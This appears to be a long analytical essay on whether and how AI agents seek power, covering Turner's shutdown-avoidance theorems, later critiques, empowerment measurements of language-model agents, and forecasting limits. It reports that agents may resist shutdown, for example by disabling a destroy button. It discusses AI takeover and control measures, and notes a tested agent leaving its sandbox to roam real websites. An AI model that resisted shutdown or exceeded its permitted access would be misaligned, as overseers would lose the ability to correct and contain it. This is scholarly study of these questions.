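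Other propositions describe what an AI system would do if it tried to increase human power by this measure. In one case, a person gives the wrong command 10 per cent of the time and cares almost as much about later outcomes as about immediate ones. The system would then probably ask for confirmation once before obeying. In another, people can press one button to pause the system and another to destroy it. For most settings of the model, the system would leave the pause button working but disable the destroy button, because people would permanently lose its help if they destroyed the system.

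Heitzig and Potham also expect that such a system could gain more power than the people it serves. If it does research and shares the results, people may be unable to understand some of them. A forecaster who measured only human power could therefore see it rise while AI systems' power grew faster.

### What Turner's theorem proves

Turner and colleagues used POWER to examine instrumental convergence, a claim about most final goals. They make "most" precise by comparing each reward function with all its shufflings, which assign the same rewards to different states. One outcome is optimal for most reward functions, compared with another, if for every reward function at least as many shufflings favour the first outcome as favour the second.

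Suppose a robot can either let people shut it down permanently or enter one of three other permanent states. The four outcomes have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. Shutdown has the highest reward in 6 of the 24 possible orders, so a robot that maximizes its long-run average reward should avoid shutdown in three-quarters of cases. With 999 alternatives instead of three, it should accept shutdown in only one case in a thousand.

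The main theorem extends this to more complicated environments, for agents that maximise their long-run average reward (which corresponds to a discount factor of 1). If one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, and neither set overlaps with the remaining outcomes, these agents tend to end up in the larger set. In the proof, swapping the rewards of matching states turns any reward function that favours the smaller set into one that favours the larger set, so at least as many reward functions favour the larger set. As a result, agents tend to avoid any single end state they cannot leave, such as being shut down or dying in the video game Pac-Man. This holds even though most reward functions don't resemble Pac-Man's usual score.

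The theorem relies on the strong assumptions that the agent sees the full state of a world with finitely many states, that it finds an optimal policy, and that the world has the right symmetries. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to hold more widely, but they caution that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI agents would seek power. They also don't formally understand when seeking POWER would disempower anyone else, so the step Bales criticised, from power *to* do things to power *over* others, is still unproven.

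The claim that optimal agents seek POWER is also not true by definition. In a small environment in the paper's appendix, an agent can go north to a state with a POWER of 3/4 or north-east to one with a POWER of 2/3. If the rewards are random, going north-east is optimal two-thirds of the time, because going north is usually a detour. A forecaster who assumed that a capable agent would always move to the state with the most POWER would be wrong about most agents in this environment.

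### Does the theorem predict what AI agents will do?

In his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI system an incentive to take over the world. He also thought such a system would very probably resist correction, because most goals conflict with people's.

The philosopher David Thorstad, who had already raised five challenges to such theorems in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), thinks this reads too much into them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

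- *Goal Realization*: power would make an agent more likely to achieve its goals, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue power.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they would probably pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. So Goal Realization can be true of an agent that does not pursue power at all costs. Most people pursue some money and influence, but hardly anyone tries to control the world. An argument that AI agents will cause a catastrophe therefore needs the last of the three claims, and Thorstad argues that neither the theorems nor the leading informal arguments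 establish it.

This seems right about Turner's theorem. The theorem implies that many optimal agents would avoid being shut down, but not how far they would go to prevent it. The model in the robot example has no other agents for the robot to harm.

The bank example is less decisive. The theorem covers reward functions that include a concern for fairness, but the count also includes their shufflings, some of which reward robbery and penalise honesty. The count gives each shuffling the same weight, even though developers try to choose good reward functions, as Turner and colleagues themselves point out. Anyone who uses the theorem to make predictions has to argue that the goals AI agents end up with will resemble a random draw in the respects that matter.

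Thorstad doubts that they will. He accepts that training can produce goals developers didn't intend. For example, an agent that learned to open chests with keys then collected keys and ignored the chests. But he thinks such cases mostly involve very simple systems and that none comes close to the kind of failure a catastrophe would require. He also told GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, the model refused for sensible moral reasons.

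That answer is weak evidence about how an agent would act. Turner had already argued in his dissertation that a smart enough AI system might know what people wanted and still act on a different objective. Thorstad's point about simple systems is stronger, but it concerns the failures people have observed so far, and more capable agents might fail in ways that simple ones cannot.

### From optimal agents to trained ones

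Real AI systems are not optimal, so some later results do not assume optimality. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) study decision-making procedures that people can redirect towards different outcomes by changing a setting, such as the goal. They show that being easy to redirect is enough to produce a tendency to seek power, whether the procedure is optimal or relies on what an agent has learned. Roughly, if a procedure can be redirected towards any outcome and most outcomes require the agent to stay switched on, most settings will lead it to stay on. Turner adds that the share of settings that lead to power-seeking grows with the amount of power at stake.

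This still leaves out the effect of training. Developers train an agent on particular situations, which rules out many goals. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) therefore consider only the reward functions that fit the training data. They ask what an agent would do in a new situation where it could be shut down.

Suppose neither shutdown nor some task that the agent could repeat for ever came up in training. One reward function gives 5 for shutdown, which the agent can collect only once, and 0.1 each time it does the task. With a discount factor of 0.9, the task is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1 in total, so the agent should accept shutdown. Swapping the two rewards gives a function that fits the training data just as well, but shutdown is now worth 0.1 and the task is worth 50 in total, so the agent should avoid shutdown. A function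 that favours the task, however, can still favour it after the swap. This happens if the task gives 1 each time and shutdown gives 2. So with a high enough discount factor, at least half of the reward functions in such pairs favour avoiding shutdown.

Krakovna and Kramar's result answers one objection to Turner's theorem by showing that fitting the training data doesn't by itself remove the incentive. It doesn't fully answer Thorstad, because training might favour some of the reward functions that fit the data over others, and an agent that learned a general habit of obeying people might accept being shut down in new situations too. The result also concerns whether an agent avoids being shut down, not whether it would harm people to do so. Even when an agent has an incentive to gain power, Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that this often won't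 predict its choice, since many options can't be ranked by power.

### Has anyone measured a real AI system?

Nobody seems to have computed any of these measures for a real AI system acting in the world at large. Calculating POWER would require a list of possible states of the world, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a set of reward functions. Empowerment requires the same list and probabilities, and Heitzig and Potham's measure also requires a model of how the agent would act for each goal. These inputs would have to account for how people and other AI systems would respond. Steering power looks easier to calculate only because it ignores the effects of the agent's choices.

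Simplifying the world doesn't solve the problem, because the measured power depends on the simplification. Suppose an AI system can close a factory or keep it open. If a model has one state for each outcome, the system has 1 bit of empowerment. If the model also distinguishes 1,023 colours in which the system could paint the open factory, it has 10 bits. Heitzig and Potham list the level of detail and the choice of possible goals among the things their approach could get wrong. They leave estimating their measure in large models of the world to later work.

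The main exception comes from test environments. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) estimated a form of empowerment for agents built on several language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3. They measured how much each agent's actual behaviour influenced later states, rather than the most influence it could have had, so their estimates reflect an agent's skill as well as its options.

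Song and colleagues' method trains a program to pick out what the agent observed later from among decoys taken from other runs, both with and without knowing which action the agent took. The more knowing the action helps the program, the more influence the agent seems to have had. In two simple text games where they could also calculate empowerment directly, the estimates put situations in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 (1 would be a perfect match). When they removed the instruction to reason step by step, empowerment fell from 0.19 bits to 0.01 in one game and from 0.29 to 0.09 in the other.

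The agents also used copies of real websites in a test environment called WebArena. In three of its four areas, agents with more empowerment did better at their tasks, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. The fourth area, an online shop, showed no such relationship, perhaps because the hard part was reasoning about prices rather than navigating the site. Across all four areas combined, the correlation was only 0.39, though this was still better than for simpler measures of how varied an agent's behaviour was.

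Some high scores were misleading. An agent built on the model Qwen2.5 left the test site in 40 per cent of its runs on one type of task and wandered around external websites, including the real Reddit. It scored high on empowerment because it reached many different pages, though it was bad at the task. In a simulated customer-service job where every agent nearly always failed, smaller models scored higher because they made up invalid commands and received varied error messages. A forecaster who saw only the scores could wrongly conclude that these confused agents were powerful.

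Song and colleagues also tested whether their measure could detect when an agent gained access to something important. They changed one website so that an agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page before it could manage the shop. GPT-4o did so in 137 of 182 runs when it could remember its previous step. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.268 bits when the agent entered valid login details and −0.094 bits when it entered invalid ones. (True empowerment can't be negative, but the estimate can.) This is probably the most useful result for people who monitor AI systems, because nobody had to specify in advance that logging in mattered.

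It is still far from a measure of strategic power. The models tested are now old, and the tasks were limited to a few websites where the researchers could collect many runs. Song and colleagues acknowledge that empowerment doesn't capture an agent's indirect influence over what other agents believe and decide. Much of what Robert Moses achieved depended on that kind of influence.

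## The view that power has no single scale

POWER and empowerment both assign each situation a number, so they can rank any two situations. The philosopher Christian Tarsney shows in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that no complete ranking can reliably predict the choices of an agent with unknown goals. Political scientists already doubted that power has a single scale because they had seen strong states lose to weak ones.

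### Power as a set of lotteries

Tarsney describes an agent's situation as a decision tree. At some branching points the agent chooses the branch, and at others the branch is random, with known probabilities. Every path ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. Each strategy the agent could follow gives every outcome a probability, and this list of probabilities is called a lottery. The agent's power is the set of all the lotteries its strategies can produce.

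Suppose X, Y and Z are candidates to run a government agency. A bystander cannot change each candidate's chance of being appointed, so only one lottery over the candidates is available to the bystander. A minister who can appoint anyone can bring about any lottery, because the minister can also choose at random. Most people with some influence over the appointment can bring about more than one lottery, but not all of them.

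Tarsney assumes that an agent gives each outcome a utility between 0 and 1 and picks the lottery with the highest average utility. Forecasters don't know these utilities, so he treats them as random, subject to three conditions:

- Swapping the utilities of any two outcomes makes an assignment no more or less likely.
- No range of utilities is impossible.
- The agent almost certainly cares which outcome happens.

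He doesn't assume that every utility between 0 and 1 is equally likely, because ignorance about an agent's goals doesn't justify that.

A ranking of situations is *weakly* convergent if such an agent, offered any two of them, is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked one as the lower-ranked one. It is *strictly* convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked one, and *absolutely* convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. Each claim must hold for every distribution of utilities that meets the three conditions.

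### Four ways to compare sets of lotteries

The simplest comparison is *inclusion*. One situation gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more. For example, one job might let its holder appoint X or Y, and a second might let its holder appoint X, Y or Z. An agent whose favourite is Z will take the second job. An agent whose favourite is X or Y can get what it wants from either job, so in Tarsney's model it chooses at random. If every agent has one favourite, equally likely to be X, Y or Z, the chance of taking the second job is 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3. Inclusion is therefore strictly but not absolutely convergent.

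*Interiority* requires the larger set to extend beyond the smaller one in every direction. Suppose each candidate has a 1/3 chance, and a job would let the agent raise any one of them to 1/2, leaving 1/4 for each of the others. The job helps the agent whichever candidate it prefers, so every agent that isn't completely indifferent will take it. This makes interiority absolutely convergent. Tarsney suggests that money, energy or computing power might increase an agent's power in this way, though he admits that this idealises them, since few resources help with every goal.

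Both comparisons apply only if one situation offers everything the other does, and most real choices close off something. Tarsney therefore also considers versions that allow one outcome to be swapped for another. For example, a job with the power to appoint Y or Z doesn't offer everything offered by a job with the power to appoint only X, but it does once X and Y are swapped. This seems reasonable if nobody knows which candidates the agent likes.

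*Permuted inclusion*, however, is only weakly convergent, because the extra power may not attract any more agents. Suppose one job gives X a 1/2 chance, Y 1/3 and Z 1/6. A second job offers a choice between the same chances with X and Y swapped, and a 2/3 chance for Y with 1/6 for each of the others. The second job has more power by this comparison. But Z's chance is always 1/6, so agents that prefer X to Y take the first job and agents that prefer Y to X take the second, and the two groups are equally likely. The additional lottery helps only agents that would have taken the second job anyway.

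*Permuted interiority* requires the smaller set, after relabelling, to lie wholly inside the larger one, which is enough to make the comparison strictly convergent again. There are still exceptions. Suppose an agent can choose between a lottery that gives candidate X an 80 per cent chance and Y and Z 10 per cent each, and a job that lets it appoint Y or toss a coin between Y and either rival. The job offers more power in this sense, but an agent that wants only X would turn it down.

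### Why no complete ranking works

These comparisons leave many pairs of situations unranked. Tarsney's main negative result is that no ranking can fill all the gaps and still predict what agents will choose.

With three candidates, his proof compares a veto with an endorsement. In the veto (option A), the agent rules out one candidate, and the other two have a 1/2 chance each. In the endorsement (option B), the agent raises one candidate's chance to 3/5 and leaves the others with 1/5 each. The table shows the best average utility that two kinds of agent can get.

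| Agent | Option A: veto | Option B: endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Dreads one candidate (utility 0) and is happy with either of the others (utility 1) | 1 | 4/5 |
| Wants one candidate (utility 1) and has no use for the others (utility 0) | 1/2 | 3/5 |

If forecasters know only that the agent dreads one of the three candidates, with each equally likely, they should expect it to choose the veto. If they know only that it wants one of the three, they should expect it to choose the endorsement. Both states of knowledge treat the candidates alike. Both violate Tarsney's second condition by ruling out other patterns of utility, but distributions that meet his conditions can come arbitrarily close to either. Ranking one option above the other will therefore fail for some distributions, whichever is put first. Ranking them as equal also fails, because it would require the agent to be equally likely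 to choose each under every distribution.

The conflict remains when there are more outcomes. In Tarsney's general version with ten outcomes, an agent that only wants to avoid one of them does better with the veto, which gives it 1, than with the endorsement, which gives it 11/12. An agent that wants only one of them does better with the endorsement, getting 1/4 instead of 1/9.

With three candidates, whether the veto or the endorsement is better depends on how much the agent values the middle one. If the worst has utility 0, the best has utility 1 and the middle one has utility *m*, the veto is worth (1 + *m*)/2 and the endorsement is worth 3/5 + *m*/5, so the veto is better whenever *m* is more than 1/3. If all three utilities are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, *m* is also uniform after rescaling, and two-thirds of agents will choose the veto. POWER is also higher for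 the veto under this assumption (0.625 against 0.6), and so is empowerment (about 0.58 bits against 0.21). But if each possible goal rewards only one candidate, POWER is higher for the endorsement.

Forecasters can thus get a complete ranking if they make assumptions about the agent's goals. Evidence about how developers train AI agents might justify some of these assumptions, but the concept of power alone can't. For instance, an AI system trained mainly to avoid a few disasters should value vetoes, while one with a single ambitious target should value the means to achieve it.

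### Is the usefulness of power trivial?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects that some definitions make it trivially true that power is useful. If power means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without incurring costs, then it is useful for any ends, but only in the sense that birthday candles are useful if they cost nothing to have, which is no reason to conclude that superintelligent AI systems will collect them.

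If power means having more options, the claim that power is useful is no longer trivially true, and Gallow doubts that it is always true. Choosing from a long menu takes effort, and a person may reasonably prefer a short list that someone else has picked. Other people may also resent an agent that has more options than they do.

Like Thorstad, Gallow denies that agents will always pursue what would be useful to have. He won't try to become a billionaire, for instance, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Some people reply that a superintelligent system could acquire resources so easily that the drawbacks wouldn't matter. Gallow points out that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about the system's desires. A system that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to stop and gather resources on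 the way.

Tarsney quotes the charge of triviality and replies that his results about inclusion and interiority are elementary but still informative. Unlike the definition Gallow calls trivial, his definition of power doesn't depend on what the agent wants. His results also imply that if one situation beats another by interiority, any agent that cares about the outcomes will accept a small enough risk of a bad result to reach it.

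The results also cover more specific goals, such as survival and gathering information. An agent that no longer exists has a single lottery. If it could have got the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing, survival gives it at least as much power and usually more. Free information works similarly, because the agent can always ignore what it learns.

Tarsney has a good answer to the charge of triviality, but his strongest results apply to very few real choices, as he acknowledges. They also don't show how much an agent would give up for power, which is the point at issue in Gallow's billionaire example. Gallow finds that random desires make an agent somewhat more likely to leave less to chance, preserve its present desires and keep more choices open. He doesn't find better than even odds that it will promote its own survival or acquire resources. He and Tarsney seem to disagree about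 survival partly because Tarsney's argument assumes that a surviving agent could still bring about whatever would have happened without it.

Bales's point that one party can gain power without another losing it also holds for power in Tarsney's sense. In Tarsney's example, friends ordering a pizza all want mushrooms and green peppers, but each would go along with whatever toppings another suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Once people want different things and won't defer, one person's power to get a result depends partly on others lacking the power to prevent it. Like Turner and colleagues, Tarsney leaves open when seeking power would mean disempowering others.

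### Kinds of power that come apart

Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, argue that people who worry about AI systems seeking power may mean three different things by "power". *Resource control* is the ability to allocate or withhold what matters to humanity, which includes directing other people. *Goal-robust power* is being well placed to achieve one's own goals even if events go badly. Someone on the way to an airport has more of it if they can afford a taxi when the bus breaks down. *Goal-agnostic power* is how likely an agent is to get what it wants, as judged by an observer who doesn't know what that is.

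The president of the United States controls more resources than anyone else, but the job would not suit someone who wants to play professional baseball or avoid the press. Most people would probably accept an easy $10 million, while many would avoid becoming president. The money may therefore give more goal-agnostic power than the presidency, even though it gives far less control over what happens to humanity.

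Levinstein and Rushing expect capable AI agents to seek goal-robust power, but are much less sure that the agents will therefore seek control of resources. An agent that wants a large following on Twitter could write scathing posts, pay people to follow it or take over the world, and its best choice would depend on its abilities and circumstances. Their personal estimate is a 25 per cent chance that an advanced system would seek power in a way that threatens humanity's existence. Because goal-agnostic power depends on the observer's beliefs, two forecasters with different guesses about AI systems' goals could rank the same systems differently without either being wrong.

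A more familiar division separates dominance, bargaining power and getting what one wants. Zhu Di, emperor of China from 1402 to 1424, had dominance. Foreign envoys brought him gifts and made a show of submission, but he often sent them home with gifts worth more than theirs, so his authority didn't necessarily make him good at getting things in trade. Kevin Systrom, a founder of Instagram, presumably gained a great deal of bargaining power when Facebook bought the company for $1 billion in 2012, but he had few people to command because it had only 13 employees.

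Benjamin Jesty, an English dairy farmer, had little wealth or authority. During a smallpox outbreak in 1774, he deliberately infected his wife and children with cowpox because he knew that milkmaids who had caught it didn't get smallpox. Edward Jenner popularised the same technique about twenty years later. Louis XV of France, despite his wealth and authority, died of smallpox the same year Jesty protected his family.

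The ability to get what one wants has no single scale. Jesty's knowledge couldn't help him prove a theorem or reverse ageing, and Louis couldn't simply buy it, because few people had it and most people couldn't tell a real remedy from a fake. Dominance and bargaining power each come close to having a scale. If Bob backs down when Alice threatens him, and Carol backs down when Bob threatens her, Carol will usually back down for Alice too. Where many people trade many goods, nearly everything has a price, so money is a fair measure of what someone can get from others.

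One possible exception is a general skill at solving poorly understood problems. If some people have this skill, it would be especially valuable alongside money because it would help with what money can't buy, and it would put some of the remaining kinds of power on a common scale.

It is also unclear how much dominance would matter to advanced AI systems. If it evolved as an easy way for animals to avoid harmful fights, highly capable agents might rely on it very little and gain influence through trade and invention instead. But defence, law and taxation all rest on dominance, so it could remain crucial however intelligent the agents become. It might even matter more if intelligence became abundant, since insights like Jesty's would be easy to come by. For now, the case that dominance will remain crucial seems stronger, because a government can tax or seize what a rich company owns.

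### Can states convert one kind of power into another?

The differences between these kinds of power would matter less if power were fungible, and scholars of international relations have long argued about how fungible it is. Their main puzzle is why states with large armies and economies so often fail to get their way. David Baldwin called this "the paradox of unrealized power" in *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979). He had in mind cases such as the American failure in Vietnam.

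One explanation for strong states' failures is that they lack the skill or will to use what they have. Baldwin's preferred explanation is that analysts wrongly assume resources that work in one situation will work in another. He compares the loser to a card player who "had a great bridge hand but happened to be playing poker". Nuclear bombers may deter a nuclear attack, but they can't rescue a captured ship at short notice. He therefore wants anyone who calls a state powerful to specify the *scope* of its power (what it can get others to do) and its *domain* (whom it can get to do it).

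Baldwin argues that political power has no equivalent of money. The owner of an oil field can easily exchange it for a factory because both have a price in money, but a state that can deter a nuclear attack can't easily convert that ability into leadership of the developing world. Some resources are more fungible than others, and he ranks money, time, information and a reputation for credible threats or promises among the more fungible. But even a valuable resource can be a liability in the wrong setting, as nuclear weapons would be for a candidate for mayor of New Haven who threatened voters with them.

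In *American foreign policy and the fungibility of force* (1996), Robert Art argued that military power helps a state in many matters besides war. For example, an ally that depends on a state's army for protection may give way to that state in a trade dispute. His disagreement with Baldwin is partly one of degree. According to the defence magazine War on the Rocks, Baldwin accepted that military force is fungible, but held that its fungibility varies with the situation.

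An AI system's skill at hacking might let it steal money, which it could spend on almost anything. The same skill might be useless for gaining a legislature's trust, or harmful if anyone discovered the theft. Forecasters who say that a system is becoming more powerful should therefore specify what it could get done, and against whose opposition. Baldwin compares this to an architect asking whether there is enough material for a project, which depends on whether the project is a birdhouse or a cathedral.

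### What indices of national power predict

Even so, researchers have built indices that rate each state's power with a single number. The best known comes from the Correlates of War project, which collects data on wars since 1816. The index averages a state's shares of the world's total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military spending and military personnel.

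Michael Beckley, in *The Power of Nations* (2018), argues that such totals mislead because they ignore a country's liabilities. A large population produces a lot, but it also needs food, policing and protection. He prefers to measure what is left after these costs, and roughly approximates this by multiplying a country's gross domestic product (GDP) by its GDP per person. Suppose two countries each produce $2 trillion a year, one with a billion people and the other with 50 million. By Beckley's measure, the smaller country is twenty times as powerful.

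Beckley reports that his measure picks the winners of past wars and disputes more often than the Correlates of War index does. The First Opium War suggests why. Britain, which was much richer per person, defeated China even though China had many more people and probably a larger economy.

These results count against the strongest form of the view that power has no single scale, since one number can predict something important about a contest between states. But researchers tested the indices on a particular kind of contest, which already specifies much of the scope that Baldwin wanted analysts to state. An index that predicts who wins wars may not predict who gets a treaty signed. It can also be badly wrong about a single war, such as Vietnam, where the United States was far ahead by either measure. Beckley's measure succeeded by combining the ingredients differently, and researchers could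 judge that change only because they had two centuries of disputes to check it against. Forecasters have no comparable record of contests between AI systems and governments.

### When one actor leads on every dimension

Forecasters may not need a complete ranking. An agent that could use either the veto or the endorsement would do at least as well as an agent with only one of them, whatever its goals. An agent that could appoint any candidate outright would get a utility of 1 in both rows of the table. Similarly, if one AI system could do everything its rivals could do and more, forecasters could call it more powerful without deciding how much each ability counts. For the same reason, Tarsney thinks the incompleteness of his rankings matters less for agents that could gain nearly absolute power.

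The comparison has to be between what actors can bring about, though, because an actor with more of every resource isn't necessarily more powerful. Baldwin's examples show that some resources can hinder the actor that has them, and an AI system with enormous computing power might alarm governments that would have ignored a smaller one.

A clear leader also becomes less likely as the number of dimensions grows. If a separate coin toss decided which of two actors was ahead on each dimension, one actor would lead on every dimension a quarter of the time if there were three, but only about once in 500 times if there were ten. Real advantages tend to be correlated, since a company with more money can also buy more chips and hire better staff. How often one actor leads on everything therefore depends largely on how fungible power is, meaning how easily one kind can be converted into another.

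## The view that resources and institutions limit what strategy can achieve

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that an AI system could easily turn strategic skill into money, equipment and authority. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did, because people and institutions have to adopt it before it can do much. If AI systems could easily convert strategic skill in this way, forecasters would have good reason to watch that skill above everything else.

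Narayanan and Kapoor separate intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People today are biologically much like their distant ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Comparing an AI system's intelligence with a person's is therefore a poor way to judge what either can achieve. Their definition of power is close to that of strategic power, but it leaves out the actor's goals.

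Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. For people to lose control, though, capable systems would have to acquire a lot of power and then use it against human interests. Writers who fear superintelligence tend to think nobody can prevent AI systems from acquiring power, so they work on giving those systems the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor think the first step is the easier one to block. A company can give a system only the access its task requires, monitor what it does, make its actions reversible and have it stop automatically when something looks wrong. Engineers already use such methods to control ordinary software.

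### Why they expect influence to come slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four stages, each with its own limit on how fast it can happen: inventing a method, building products with it, individuals deciding to use the products, and that use spreading more widely through society.

The limits are strictest where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. This caution is well founded. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had done well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results depended partly on doctors having already spotted the disease.

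Learning from experience is also slower in the real world than in simulation. AlphaZero took only a few hours of playing against itself to become better at chess than any human. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to go through a similar process because nobody could let them crash millions of times. Even where safety matters less, people have to reorganise their work to benefit from a new technology. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until their owners redesigned them around production lines.

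In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor add that many limits on AI systems' power are "external" to the systems, so a system couldn't remove them by improving its own design. They expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities advance quickly, and say that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their thesis. They have kept to this view, and in *At a glance* they list a June 2026 essay arguing that AI hasn't replaced software engineers and won't.

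### Does influence have to wait for wide adoption?

Electricity took a long time to change a whole economy, but an AI system might need only one adopter to gain influence. Kokotajlo gives the example of a political faction with a hidden AI strategist. The faction would still have to get its plans past voters, courts and rivals.

Robert Moses's career supports both this view and the opposing one. His skill couldn't save him once the governor took away his position, but before that he had helped draft the laws that were supposed to limit him. An AI system could likewise change the external limits on it if it can influence the people who set them.

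Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis is partly a recommendation, since they write that many of the limits on AI "are (and should be)" external. Using it as a forecast requires predicting that people will impose those limits. They expect market forces to push firms in that direction. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo had the best safety record and did well, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit and Cruise fell behind after losing its licence. But Uber and Cruise suffered for failures that everyone could see. Customers and regulators would have no such failure to react to if a system did its job well while gradually gaining influence over its employer.

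*AI is not normal technology*, a reply from 2026, makes a different objection. It grants that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this shows AI will go on behaving like earlier technologies. This is a fair point about the logic. Both sides would expect slow adoption in the early years, so it can't settle which of them is right.

### Why intelligence can't buy long forecasts

Another sceptical argument applies even when people have already given a system money and authority. Planning requires prediction, and some things are impossible to predict far ahead.

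In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. If a forecaster's initial measurement is off by ε, the error after time *t* is about ε × e^(λ*t*), where λ (lambda) is the rate at which errors grow. The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some limit *L*, which happens at time

*T* = (1/λ) × ln(*L*/ε)

The length of the forecast grows with the logarithm of the measurement's precision, so each extra day requires multiplying the precision by the same factor.

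Jeffrey Heninger (2023), a researcher at AI Impacts, illustrates this with pinball. Each time the ball hits one of the table's round disks, uncertainty about its position grows roughly fivefold. Suppose the disks are 2.5 centimetres wide and a forecast fails once its error is as large as a disk.

| Bounces to forecast | Precision needed at the start |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 millimetre |
| 3 | 0.2 millimetres |
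| 6 | 1.6 micrometres |
| 12 | 0.1 nanometres, about the size of an atom |

A system that could measure the ball a thousand times more precisely than its rival could predict only about four more bounces. Quantum physics rules out perfect measurement, so no amount of intelligence would make the ball's path predictable beyond a dozen or so bounces.

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) dispute the common assumption that a sufficiently intelligent system could vastly outperform humans at nearly everything. They argue that some tasks leave little room above human performance. Some are so easy that people already do them almost perfectly, such as noughts and crosses, and others are so hard that nobody can do them well, such as making long forecasts in pinball. Chess is neither that easy nor that hard, so machines could pull far ahead of people.

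AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) suggests that some human behaviour may be chaotic, like pinball. It reports that when neurons behave chaotically, errors in predicting them typically grow large in less than a second. If so, an AI system could not find the perfect argument by testing thousands of them on an exact simulation of the person it wanted to persuade. It also could not carry out the kind of plan found in some stories about AI takeover, where a remark to one person slightly changes their tone of voice with the next and starts a chain of events that kills everyone.

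The argument is strong against plans like that one, but weaker against ordinary persuasion. Neurons can also behave non-chaotically, and researchers don't know how much chaos in neurons affects a person's behavior. Heninger and Johnson also point out that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its exact path is not. For example, a shopkeeper can predict that most customers will like a discount without predicting which neurons will fire.

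### Steering needs feedback more than foresight

In a LessWrong discussion of Heninger's example, under *You can't predict a game of pinball*, a commenter argued that the more control an agent has over outcomes, the less it needs accurate long-range forecasts.

The pinball figures show why. Suppose a player could locate the ball to within a millimetre after every bounce and nudge it back on course. The error would grow to five millimetres before the next correction, then shrink again, so the player could keep the ball near its intended path for a hundred bounces without forecasting more than one bounce ahead. AI Impacts makes the same point about the weather, which people can partly control by seeding clouds, provided they make daily adjustments.

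A good strategist also avoids plans that depend on unpredictable events. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* wrote that a system asked for plans would come up with ones that don't require predicting such events. It could, for instance, keep cash in reserve or make allies on both sides of an election.

Chaos limits everyone, including a government trying to contain an AI system. Neither can make long forecasts, so the system only needs to respond to surprises better than its opponents do. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* similarly concludes that such a system would have limits, but that they wouldn't stop it from outsmarting humanity. Heninger himself thinks intelligence gives some advantage even in chaotic situations.

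To use feedback, however, the agent must be able to see what happened, have the authority to change course, and wait for results. If it learns only once a quarter how a policy worked, ten corrections will take two and a half years. It may also need to experiment on people or organisations, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that societies will allow AI systems to do this quickly and on a large scale. This connects the argument from chaos to their argument about institutions, because a strategist can manage with short forecasts only if it is in a position to observe and correct.

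### AI systems in forecasting tournaments

Narayanan and Kapoor made a testable prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They think most of the remaining error comes from chance. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they explain that better data or training could still reduce the error, but that a computer can't win at forecasting by doing far more calculation, as it can in chess.

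The forecasting platform Metaculus tested this in early 2026 by comparing a team of top AI forecasters with a team of ten professionals on 99 questions. A score of zero means the teams were equally accurate. The AI team scored −1.25, slightly behind the professionals, though the 95 per cent confidence interval of −4.87 to 2.37 includes zero. It had scored −20.03 in the previous comparison, in the second quarter of 2025. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still beat every AI system.

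In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, a report on its own benchmark. It found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, who are people with exceptional forecasting records. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate from those. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to comparing improving AI systems with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment has a stake in the comparison because it sells human forecasts, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness.

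Another problem, which Dominus (2026) raises in *The copier line*, is that AI systems and superforecasters might score alike on ForecastBench questions that come from prediction markets because both stay close to the market price. Forecasters are given that price, and by August 2026 none had reliably beaten it, after a correction for the number of forecasters tested.

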